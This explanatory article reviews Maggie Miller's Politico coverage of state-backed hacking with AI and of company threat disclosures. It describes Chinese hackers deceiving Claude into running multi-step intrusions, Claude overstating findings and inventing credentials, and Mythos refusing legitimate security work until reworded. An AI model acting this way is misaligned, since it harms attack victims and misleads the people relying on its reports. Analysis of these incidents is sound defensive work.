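# Maggie Miller's Politico reporting on state-backed hackers and generative AI

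## Who Maggie Miller is and how AI companies report hacking by states

Maggie Miller is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity for Politico, a news organisation focused mainly on government and policy in Washington. Much of her work concerns state-backed hackers, groups that break into computer systems for a government or with its support. Since early 2024, companies that make chatbots (programs that use large language models to answer requests in text) have reported that such groups use their products. By 2025, AI had also appeared in Miller's stories about foreign hackers. The subject is awkward to report on because much of the evidence is held by the companies that sell the chatbots.

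### Career and beat

Miller had no technical background when she began covering cybersecurity. She graduated from American University in 2017 with a degree in journalism and spent her first years in the field at Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication that follows regulation. According to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks journalists' job moves, she covered election security, autonomous vehicles, rules for internet-connected devices and cybersecurity debates in Congress for the publication. In May 2019 she moved to The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, where she covered the 2020 election and the SolarWinds affair, in which Russian government hackers got into US federal agencies through compromised software.

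Miller's last day at The Hill was 29 December 2021, and she started at Politico in mid-January 2022. The days and months come from Talking Biz News. The year comes from Miller, who said in a Forcepoint podcast interview, *Understanding Cyber Threats in Elections and Infrastructure with Maggie Miller* (2024), that she joined at the beginning of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and for about two months she wrote about little else.

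Miller's beat combines foreign hacking and federal policy. On the social network Bluesky, Miller (2025) linked to her stories on a breach of the federal courts' electronic filing system, the choice of a new deputy director for the National Security Agency, and staff cuts at the Pentagon agency that secures military networks. In one story from that August, she reported that intruders had breached at least seven federal agencies through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and that Microsoft blamed Chinese hackers. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause harm.

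Miller described how she chose stories at The Hill in *What Maggie Miller of The Hill looks for in a cybersecurity story* (2020), an interview published by the communications firm Gregory Agency. She said she always asks how a story relates to the federal government and what it means for the American public. Her examples were a big data breach at a well-known company and the outcome of a congressional hearing. She said the fine detail of regulation, which she used to cover for specialists, often did not suit general readers. She valued sources who reply quickly, give concise but detailed insight, and can explain a problem so that most readers understand it.

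That interview dates from November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before her AI coverage, so it is evidence only of her general habits. Those habits still affect the AI stories. Executives at security companies are often quick, clear and available, and they feature heavily in her 2026 reporting, but they also sell defences against the threat they describe.

Miller has been somewhat wary of raising alarm. Asked in 2020 which election story the press had underrated, she named how secure the vote had been. In the Forcepoint interview, recorded in October 2024, she said the hackers who take voting machines apart every year at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas always find vulnerabilities, but a voter who started dismantling a machine at a polling place would be very noticeable. She said AI could "supercharge" cyberattacks and would remove the bad grammar that gives away many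 fraudulent emails, but she did not want to sound like "huge doomsday". From what she had heard, AI fakes had affected the 2024 campaign less than people had feared. With AI, too, there is often a gap between what an expert can do in a test and what attackers do in practice.

Some of Miller's stories, including the one on SharePoint, run only in Politico Pro, a subscription service that started in 2011 and sells alerts and analysis to people who work on policy. Only part of her work is therefore on the open web. Politico Pro also covers AI and hacking. Its unsigned briefing *Washington's Fight Over Advanced AI* deals with security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

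The evidence for how Miller covers hackers and AI comes from three stories with her byline. Her 2025 story is about a Justice Department crackdown on North Koreans who posed as remote IT workers. Miller and Mak's *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington* (2026) is about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nickel and Miller's *'It's a hurricane warning'* (2026) is about how soon China might have equally capable models.

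### How a threat disclosure comes about

A threat disclosure is a company's public report of misuse or attacks it detected, usually naming the suspected group and its methods. Security firms published such reports long before chatbots existed, and AI companies later took up the practice. Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign is a convenient example of the process.

Reports of state hacking begin when an AI company notices suspicious use of its chatbot. A commercial chatbot runs on computers its maker owns or rents, so the maker can monitor requests and replies. Software flags suspicious patterns, such as an account that keeps asking for help with malicious code, and investigators then look further. Anthropic's team for this work is called Threat Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025),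 the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

The next step is attribution, a judgement about who carried out the attack, made with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators compare internet addresses, payment details, working hours, language, choice of targets and favourite tools with what they or others already know. Sometimes the evidence points to a group with a long public history. Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* (2024) reported that the users Microsoft and OpenAI named in their February 2024 findings included Forest Blizzard, a hacking team tied to the Russian military. Other researchers had followed that team for years under the name Fancy Bear, so they could compare the new claim with their own records. Anthropic, by contrast, gave the group it caught a label of its own, GTG-1002. Outsiders can do much less with a new label unless the company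 also publishes technical traces that other investigators can look for.

A company's stated confidence matters as much as the name of the group it blames. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, as Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, noted. OpenAI (2025), a June report on ten cases of misuse, used looser wording that varied by case: four "likely" had a Chinese origin, one came "apparently" from the Philippines, and some attempts at covert influence were "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. Reporters have to keep those qualifiers. They also have to distinguish Chinese origin from state backing, since an operation that originates in China may be the work of a ministry, a contractor or an ordinary criminal.

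Anthropic then investigated, banned the accounts, extended its detection systems to cover the new pattern, and notified the authorities and industry partners, according to a client summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In other cases a company may warn the intended victims directly. A ban stops the group from using those accounts, but the company can no longer see what the group does next, which may be to open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

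Finally, the company publishes a selection of its cases. Anthropic published its report about two months after it detected the campaign. OpenAI presented its ten cases as case studies. Companies have decent reasons to hold material back. Victims may want privacy, police may be investigating, and a full account of how the company caught one group would help another avoid the same mistakes. But readers never learn how many cases the company left out, so the number of published cases doesn't measure how much state hacking involves AI. A rise from one year to the next could mean more misuse, better detection, or a company disclosing more of what it finds.

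### What a reporter can and cannot check

Outsiders can check much of a disclosure. A reporter can ask the authorities whether they received a warning, look for victims, and ask rival security firms whether they have seen the same group. If the company released technical traces, outside specialists can search for them in their own records. Independent testers can test whether the model does what the hackers supposedly got it to do.

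The AI company's logs contain the hackers' requests, the answers they received and the number of failed attempts, and the company alone decides who sees them. If a company estimates how much of an operation its model performed, a reporter can ask how it reached the figure but usually cannot repeat the calculation.

AI companies also see only some of the hacking done with their models. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign only because it happened on Anthropic's platform, where a team was watching for abuse. Hackers who download a model and run it on their own machines leave no record with its maker. Even on its own platform, a company may see a hacker ask for an exploit and never find out whether the exploit worked.

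AI companies also have a commercial interest in reporting hacking by states. A report that spies have been using a company's chatbot is embarrassing, but it also works as an advertisement, because it implies that the model is good enough to be worth misusing and the investigators are good enough to notice. Anthropic's report opens by calling its safety measures sophisticated and generally effective, then describes the people who got round them. The company has a political interest too. Nickel and Miller quoted a blog post in which Anthropic called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. An attribution to China suits that position, which is a reason to want to see the evidence for it, though not to think it false. In the May 2026 story, Miller and Mak addressed the doubt about commercial motives and concluded from testers' accounts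 that the mystique around the new models was "not just marketing".

The companies' reports still matter, because often nobody else has the evidence. When Google described in January 2025 how groups from China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and elsewhere used its Gemini chatbot, Fortune (2025) observed that the public now had some details about how government-backed hackers use such tools. A victim's technicians can find the malicious code on their network, but the code seldom shows whether a chatbot helped to write it, so reporters would have much less to examine without the companies' disclosures.

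Miller's North Korean story relies on another kind of evidence, from criminal investigations. North Korean operatives had taken remote jobs at about 100 US companies under false identities to earn money for the regime's weapons programme. The Justice Department described searches in 16 states of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms", where people in the US help such workers pass as local staff. The FBI seized around 200 laptops, and prosecutors charged people by name, so a court can test these claims. The story gives little evidence of AI's role, which it mentions in one clause. Miller cited cybersecurity experts as saying that the operatives used "sophisticated AI tools", along with stolen identities, to get through interviews and hiring. She did not name the tools or say whether the scheme would have failed without them.

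By late 2026, government agencies were describing AI-assisted attacks they had observed themselves. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked" increase across sectors. These agencies don't sell chatbots, so the most obvious objection to the companies' reports, commercial interest, doesn't apply to theirs.

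### Use, novelty and harm

Claims about hackers and AI tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether states used AI, whether AI let them do something new, and whether it caused more harm.

Hackers' use of AI is the easiest thing to establish, and company logs are good evidence of it, but that use varies widely. The hackers in the 2024 disclosure were writing deceptive emails and reading up on potential targets, tasks similar to what an office worker might do with the same chatbot. In Anthropic's 2025 case, they relied on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction.

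An attack that is familiar to security professionals can still be new to the group that carries it out. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that AI may do more to increase the number of people who can carry out attacks than to make new kinds of attack possible. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which expects mid-level attackers, including North Korea, to gain the most because they are skilled enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the resources to work at speed and scale. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* (Otto, 2026) reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. A reporter who calls these a new kind of attack goes beyond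 the evidence, which shows a real change in speed and scale.

Harm is the hardest to show, because it requires a comparison with what the same hackers would have achieved without AI. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) pointed out that state hackers had long had the upper hand without it, and the SolarWinds breach took place before any of these chatbots was on the market. A novel use of AI does not by itself show how much harm it caused. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the hackers got into only "a small number" of roughly 30 targets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

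More serious evidence of harm arrived in December 2026. The New York Times reported, in a passage that Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) reproduced, that hackers tied to China were "most likely" behind recent intrusions into government systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use. It also reported that the attackers had an advanced AI hacking tool. The intrusions clearly did damage, but the hackers might have done some of it without the tool, since Chinese groups had been getting into federal networks for years before they had one.

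## The company disclosures of 2024 and 2025, and how new the threat was judged to be

The first disclosures by AI companies described less serious activity than the intrusions of December 2026. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers were using chatbots for research, translation and routine coding. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used AI agents for most of the work in a spying campaign. The argument that followed, especially over Anthropic's report, was more about how much difference the products made than about whether hackers had used them.

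No known story by Miller covers either disclosure, though Politico Pro may have carried one for its subscribers. Her closest remarks were about AI and cyberattacks, in the Forcepoint interview of October 2024. The only company finding on AI she cited there was Microsoft's, which linked China to AI-generated propaganda images that played on divisions in American society. She added that the reach of such posts matters, and that most of those she had seen had not found a large audience. In the autumn of 2025, when the more dramatic hacking reports came out, Miller was posting on Bluesky about other matters, including the hacking of the Congressional Budget Office.

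### February 2024: five groups with chatbot accounts

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published companion reports. Microsoft described its report as research on "emerging threats in the age of AI". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) listed five groups whose accounts the company had closed. The groups' names are Microsoft's, and the second word of each indicates a country. In the table, phishing means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software, and a script is a short program that automates a task.

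| Group | Country | What it used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; fixing code and writing scripts; text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies and other hacking groups; coding help; common ways to hide a running program |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with app and web code; text probably meant for phishing; ways malicious software avoids detection |
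| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts and organisations that work on Asia-Pacific defence; understanding publicly known vulnerabilities; simple scripts; phishing drafts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; help with scripts |

A few of these requests, such as Salmon Typhoon's questions about hiding programs, point towards an attack. A search engine could have answered many of the rest.

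OpenAI had concluded from earlier tests with outside security experts that GPT-4, its current model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. It found the five groups' behaviour consistent with that conclusion. Microsoft's assessment was similar. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Stops Hack Attempts by 5 State-Sponsored Cybercrime Groups* quotes Microsoft as writing that the research had uncovered no "significant attacks" using the models it watched most closely, and describing "early-stage, incremental moves".

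OpenAI did not say whether Emerald Sleet sent its phishing drafts or fooled anyone with them. Its reassurance also applied to GPT-4 and could not hold for long after newer models replaced it.

Fortune (2024) reported the news alongside a much larger warning from April 2023, when Jen Easterly, then director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Congress that the two "epoch-defining" threats and challenges were China and AI. The five cases neither confirmed nor refuted her warning, since she was talking about where the technology might lead.

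### October 2025: existing methods, done faster

Twenty months later, OpenAI's judgement had barely changed. When it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that October, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, including some used for scams and covert propaganda. It found no evidence of new hacking tactics, or that its models had given anyone novel offensive abilities. The models had refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably used them elsewhere.

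Only one of the three hacking cases had a fairly firm link to a state. A cluster of Chinese-language accounts overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked, and somebody had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address also used to register a ChatGPT account. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought the activity had the hallmarks of work for Chinese intelligence.

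The users were competent but unsophisticated. They discussed encrypting their traffic in detail, then used a simple key that never changed. They had ChatGPT polish polite emails in several languages but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

In another case, Korean-language accounts behaved much as security firms expect North Korean hackers to, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute them to North Korea. The remaining case involved Russian-speaking criminals.

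Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters that hackers and propagandists had mostly used ChatGPT to improve their existing tactics. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, he also warned that because these users work with several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of what they do with any one. The Chinese-language users had asked ChatGPT how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.

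Nimmo's warning makes his judgement less reassuring. OpenAI could establish that ChatGPT had added little, but the same people might have got more from a model OpenAI could not monitor. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in finding that its product had given hackers nothing new. The overlap with Proofpoint's and Volexity's work gives some outside support to the identification of the Chinese group, but not to OpenAI's estimate of how much ChatGPT helped.

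### August 2025: fake employees and AI agents

Anthropic had already reported cases in which AI did more. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August, described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. It also described a Chinese hacker who used Claude as an assistant for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases.

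The same report adds detail to the North Korean job fraud that Miller covered in 2025. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of the operatives' use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job, while 10 percent was interview preparation. So AI seems to have mattered at least as much after hiring as before it. Anthropic also wrote that the operatives appeared unable to code or communicate professionally without Claude, which would mean North Korea no longer had to spend years training skilled workers. This claim is harder to establish, because the company's logs record when someone asked for help and are much weaker evidence of what that person could have done alone.

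### The November 2025 campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 used an AI agent against roughly 30 targets chosen by a state, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

The hackers had built a program that divided an attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. They deceived the model about the purpose of the work. An operator entered a target, and Claude mapped its network, looked for vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on further systems, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It kept notes, which let operators stop an attack and resume it later. Anthropic saw signs that the group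 later handed its access to other teams.

People still made the most important decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and chose which data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and give permission.

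Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. A person cannot type that fast, so software must have been sending the requests to Claude. The speed is weaker evidence of how much judgement Claude exercised, because ordinary hacking tools also run automatically.

The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. If the estimate leaves out that preparation, as the phrase "tactical work" suggests, the human share of the project was larger than 10 to 20 percent. But Anthropic also described the operators' share as a percentage of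 "total effort", which makes it unclear whether the estimate includes preparation.

Klein gave a more informative comparison when he said the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This is an estimate of the labour saved, and it does not show that the hackers did anything ten skilled people could not. It also rests on Anthropic's own reading of its logs.

### Who was behind it

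Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for attributing the campaign to China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. The overlap with known groups is stronger evidence than the working hours, which are easy to fake, but the data showing that overlap has not been made public.

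China has denied US accusations that it uses AI to steal data from American citizens and companies. That denial is broader than this case and doesn't address the evidence Klein described.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product when they had access to their own private models. She thought "they did want to be seen", as a message to Washington about what they could do.

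The other disclosures make that explanation less persuasive. Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon had used OpenAI's models by early 2024, the phishing group used ChatGPT in 2025, and the hacker who attacked Vietnamese targets relied on Claude for nine months. Chinese groups evidently use American AI for routine work and accept some risk of exposure. They may simply have wanted the better tool. Jones (2025) observed in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that choosing Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek highlighted Anthropic's lead.

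### Was it a first?

In its public summary, Anthropic said it believed this was "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". Both "believed" and "documented" limit the claim, since an earlier attack may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Some news coverage was less careful. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) stated as fact that the report had revealed the first documented case. CyberScoop's otherwise sceptical article opened by saying the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about 30 and got into a few.

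The claim that this was a first held up fairly well. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy institute memo, agreed that this appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, though it called the operation's impact unknown. Two close precedents were a similar framework that New York University researchers built earlier in 2025, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack, and an extortion case Anthropic had disclosed, in which a person more closely directed an AI agent on real networks. The critics CyberScoop quoted mostly questioned how much the first mattered, and none named an earlier state campaign of the same kind.

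Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had also reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available tools for testing network security. But the company concluded that if an AI agent can get good results from common tools, attackers have less need to invent anything, and the method could spread quickly. The use of common tools still helps defenders, who already know what those tools look like on a network.

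A stronger objection is that the framework took skilled labour to build, while Anthropic had also argued that less experienced groups could now potentially mount large attacks. A group without good developers could not have built what Klein described, but it might be able to use a copy, because the hardest part of the problem would already be solved. The case therefore shows a skilled group getting more done, but it doesn't show how soon an unskilled group could do the same.

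Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time the automation saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein said the company had avoided calling the campaign fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

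The hardest objection for Anthropic to answer in public was Beaumont's complaint that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces an intruder leaves. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps defenders with those agreements, but reporters and independent researchers still cannot use the traces to check the story.

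Easterly, by then out of government, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks and asked for much more detail. She wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic would have to publish more of its logs, including the failures, to answer those questions, because technical traces would not answer them.

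Even without those answers, Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the method gave a real advantage in speed and scale to attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden (*AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, 2025). In a video discussion, *AI-Powered espionage will favor China*, Uren and Jack (2025) named ransomware gangs, Chinese thieves of intellectual property and North Korean hackers as likely to benefit, though the campaign felt to Uren like a research project. The Council on Foreign Relations went further, calling the case "the dawn of a new era in cyber warfare". Uren's more modest reading fits the results better, because a few successes in 30 attempts may be enough for a group that will accept any target, but is a poor result for a spy who needs a particular one.

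Within two weeks, on 26 November 2025, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and the security firm Quantum Xchange to testify at a hearing the following month. The title of the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "partially autonomous", a fair summary of what Klein had said.

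A later OpenAI report, CyberScoop noted, cited no instance of anyone using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, however, again included hacking among the operations the company had disrupted, this time between December 2025 and August 2026.

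## Her May 2026 report on Mythos and GPT-5.5, and how its judgement holds up

In the spring of 2026, attention in Washington moved from what hackers had already done with chatbots, the subject of the 2024 and 2025 disclosures, to what they might do with better models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon turned out to have similar abilities.

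Miller's fullest story about these models, written with her Politico colleague Aaron Mak, appeared on 24 May 2026. It addressed whether the companies were exaggerating, a question many readers had by then.

### Nine people who had used the models

Miller and Mak interviewed nine cybersecurity researchers and technology leaders who had tried Mythos and GPT-5.5 in controlled settings. All nine said the tools were advancing much faster than expected and would permanently change digital security.

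Three of the people quoted drew on their own organisations' tests. Lee Klarich, chief product and technology officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said he had immediately considered Mythos a "game-changer" and now thought it more powerful than he had first expected. Jonathan Trull, chief information security officer at Qualys, which was testing GPT-5.5, compared the model to a company's most advanced application security engineer. Isaac Evans, chief executive of the code security company Semgrep, said Mythos had exceeded expectations. He said it was not superhuman in every respect, but its ability to write exploits stood out.

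Evans had explained his view at more length in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), an essay dated 20 April, where he also said the biggest advance was in exploits. Models often report flaws that do not exist, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can write one wastes much less of its users' time. His confidence in Anthropic's figures in April came partly from conversations with people who had early access, whereas by May he could draw on a trial.

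Evans's essay is also franker about publicity than most of what vendors wrote that spring. He thought that Anthropic's momentum and fear in the software industry had made the message echo "larger than life". He wrote that people could have said many of the same things about fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program unexpected input to make it fail. He still concluded that companies would need to spend more on code security, which Semgrep sells, and told readers that the trend had implications for his product.

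### Published findings from Cloudflare and Broadcom

Miller and Mak also drew on two companies' published accounts of their tests. These are more useful than the interviews in one way, because anyone can read the quotations in context.

Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the web security and delivery company Cloudflare, had called Mythos a "real step forward". The phrase comes from Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post about testing the model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Other advanced models had found a fair number of the same flaws, but they tended to stop at describing them, without establishing whether an attacker could use them. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit and show that it worked, so Cloudflare's engineers spent less time deciding which reports to believe.

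Cloudflare also reports in the post that Mythos sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same work after someone reworded the request. When Cloudflare let the model write its own repairs, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else. Cloudflare ends the post by noting that its products apply the defensive principles it recommends.

Miller and Mak wrote in Politico that both AI companies had limited testing to small groups of trusted organisations, but six days earlier Cloudflare had listed GPT-5.5 among generally available models, which carry extra safeguards. In a story two weeks after Miller and Mak's, Nickel and Miller referred instead to "GPT 5.5-Cyber", a separate version that may better fit the description of restricted access. The difference matters because state-backed hackers would need to steal or copy a restricted model but could open an account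 to use a public one.

The word "jolting" came from *What We Learned Testing Frontier AI Security Models Against Our Own Code*, by the chip and software company Broadcom. Its testers at first found the models "impressive but not groundbreaking". Most of the flaws from the first pass were real, but an attacker could not have used them in working conditions. The results improved greatly once the testers gave the models background on each product and a live system to experiment on, and rejected any claim without proof. Broadcom then reported discoveries that people working alone would probably never have made.

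A capable model produced ordinary results until skilled people changed how they used it, so the jolt was partly due to Broadcom's engineering. Politico's sentence links the findings to Mythos, but Broadcom wrote only about "frontier AI models" in general. Broadcom's *FAQ* confirms that the company was evaluating Mythos under a non-disclosure agreement, which may explain why it did not name the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which model found what.

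### A bank account and a SolarWinds every quarter

The story's most vivid claims are second-hand. Representative Lou Correa, a California Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told Politico after a closed briefing by Anthropic that Mythos had easily broken into his bank account. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describes what was apparently the same briefing. According to a committee aide, Anthropic's executives demonstrated live how the model finds and reasons through software vulnerabilities. Neither the aide nor a second person familiar with the session mentioned a bank account.

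Correa may have seen a mock-up or an attack on a real bank that had agreed to it, or he may have misunderstood what was on the screen. His remark is good evidence of the impression the briefing made on a lawmaker, but it is the story's weakest evidence of what Mythos can do. The report that Mythos had got past the security of Apple's macOS within days is also second-hand, though it came from The Wall Street Journal's reporting on a test.

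Evans told Miller and Mak that some people described Mythos as capable of producing "a SolarWinds every quarter", meaning that a hacker could use it to cause a breach of that size every three months. The SolarWinds breach affected more than 18,000 organisations.

Evans was repeating what others had said, and his own claim about exploits was narrower. The comparison also equates an ability with a completed operation. In 2020, Russia's hackers needed more than an exploit. They had to get inside a supplier, stay unnoticed for months and decide which of the thousands of exposed networks were worth entering. A model that writes exploits quickly makes part of that work easier, but nobody could have measured in a controlled test how much easier it makes the whole operation.

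### "Not just marketing"

Miller and Mak concluded that the mystique around the models was not just marketing, which allows that some of it was. Their evidence was enough to support that limited claim.

The agreement of all nine is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and people given early access to a scarce product have some reason to find it remarkable. Several of the nine also work for companies that benefit when customers fear attacks. Expert opinion outside the group was more divided. Four days before the Politico story, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a more measured reaction among security specialists, some of whom thought the broader response was overblown.

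However, only the people with access could say from experience how the model behaved, and several of them published unflattering findings, such as Broadcom's unimpressed first reaction. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models and has no security product to sell, reached a similar verdict. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it called the model a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly.

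Some of the story's other claims go beyond its evidence. Miller and Mak wrote that the models' abilities had outpaced "even the most skilled human minds". But Trull had rated GPT-5.5 as equal to a very good engineer, and Evans had said the uncanny results were limited to "some narrow cases". The claim that the tools will change security forever is a forecast rather than a test result, even though nine people agreed on it.

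### The Firefox fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided some of the first large numbers. It reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. It also reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

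The figures show that Firefox had hundreds of undiscovered flaws and that people using AI found them quickly. They are less helpful for judging how much of the improvement came from Mythos. Even without its 271 fixes, the other 152 are about seven times the 2025 average, so something else also raised the total. Mozilla's team had been working around the clock since February, and its later post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, credited Mythos "and other AI models".

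The count also depends on whether one counts bugs or advisory entries. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* pointed out that Mozilla's official advisory for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries. Browser makers often group several related flaws in one entry, which could account for much of the gap. Still, a headline citing 271 would give readers a rather different idea of the release than one citing 41.

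### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), dated 11 June, less than three weeks after the Politico story, is the most careful public attempt to separate the effect of the model from the effect of money. It reviews the public evidence and treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as two abilities.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index and compared Mythos with the trend in models since early 2025. The version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of that trend. The 90 percent interval is wide, at three to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

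Epoch also offered an explanation for why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

Epoch had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations were recording. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If companies had suddenly spent that much searching with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws.

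The best evidence for this doubt comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Mythos arrived. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. One project cannot settle the question, and such thoroughly searched code leaves a new model little to find. But the curl results come close to a direct comparison with earlier tools, which the Firefox numbers lack.

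Epoch also cited a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Evans's April essay offers a partial answer, which is that recognising a flaw someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it unaided. Success at the easier task also shows little about how many false alarms the model would raise in a full search.

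SecurityWeek reported that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, confirmed Mythos's strength at detecting vulnerabilities but found its other abilities more mixed. The two results differ but can both be right, because XBOW compared models with one another, whereas Epoch asked how much more a defender would find for the same money.

Epoch concluded overall that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'", almost the same words Miller and Mak had used. The review supports them on exploits, the area where Evans also saw the main advance. It gives less support to the story's broader picture of models surpassing the best human experts. According to Epoch's summary, Mozilla rated Mythos as equal to elite researchers but said it had not found any entirely new class of flaw.

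### From a test network to a defended one

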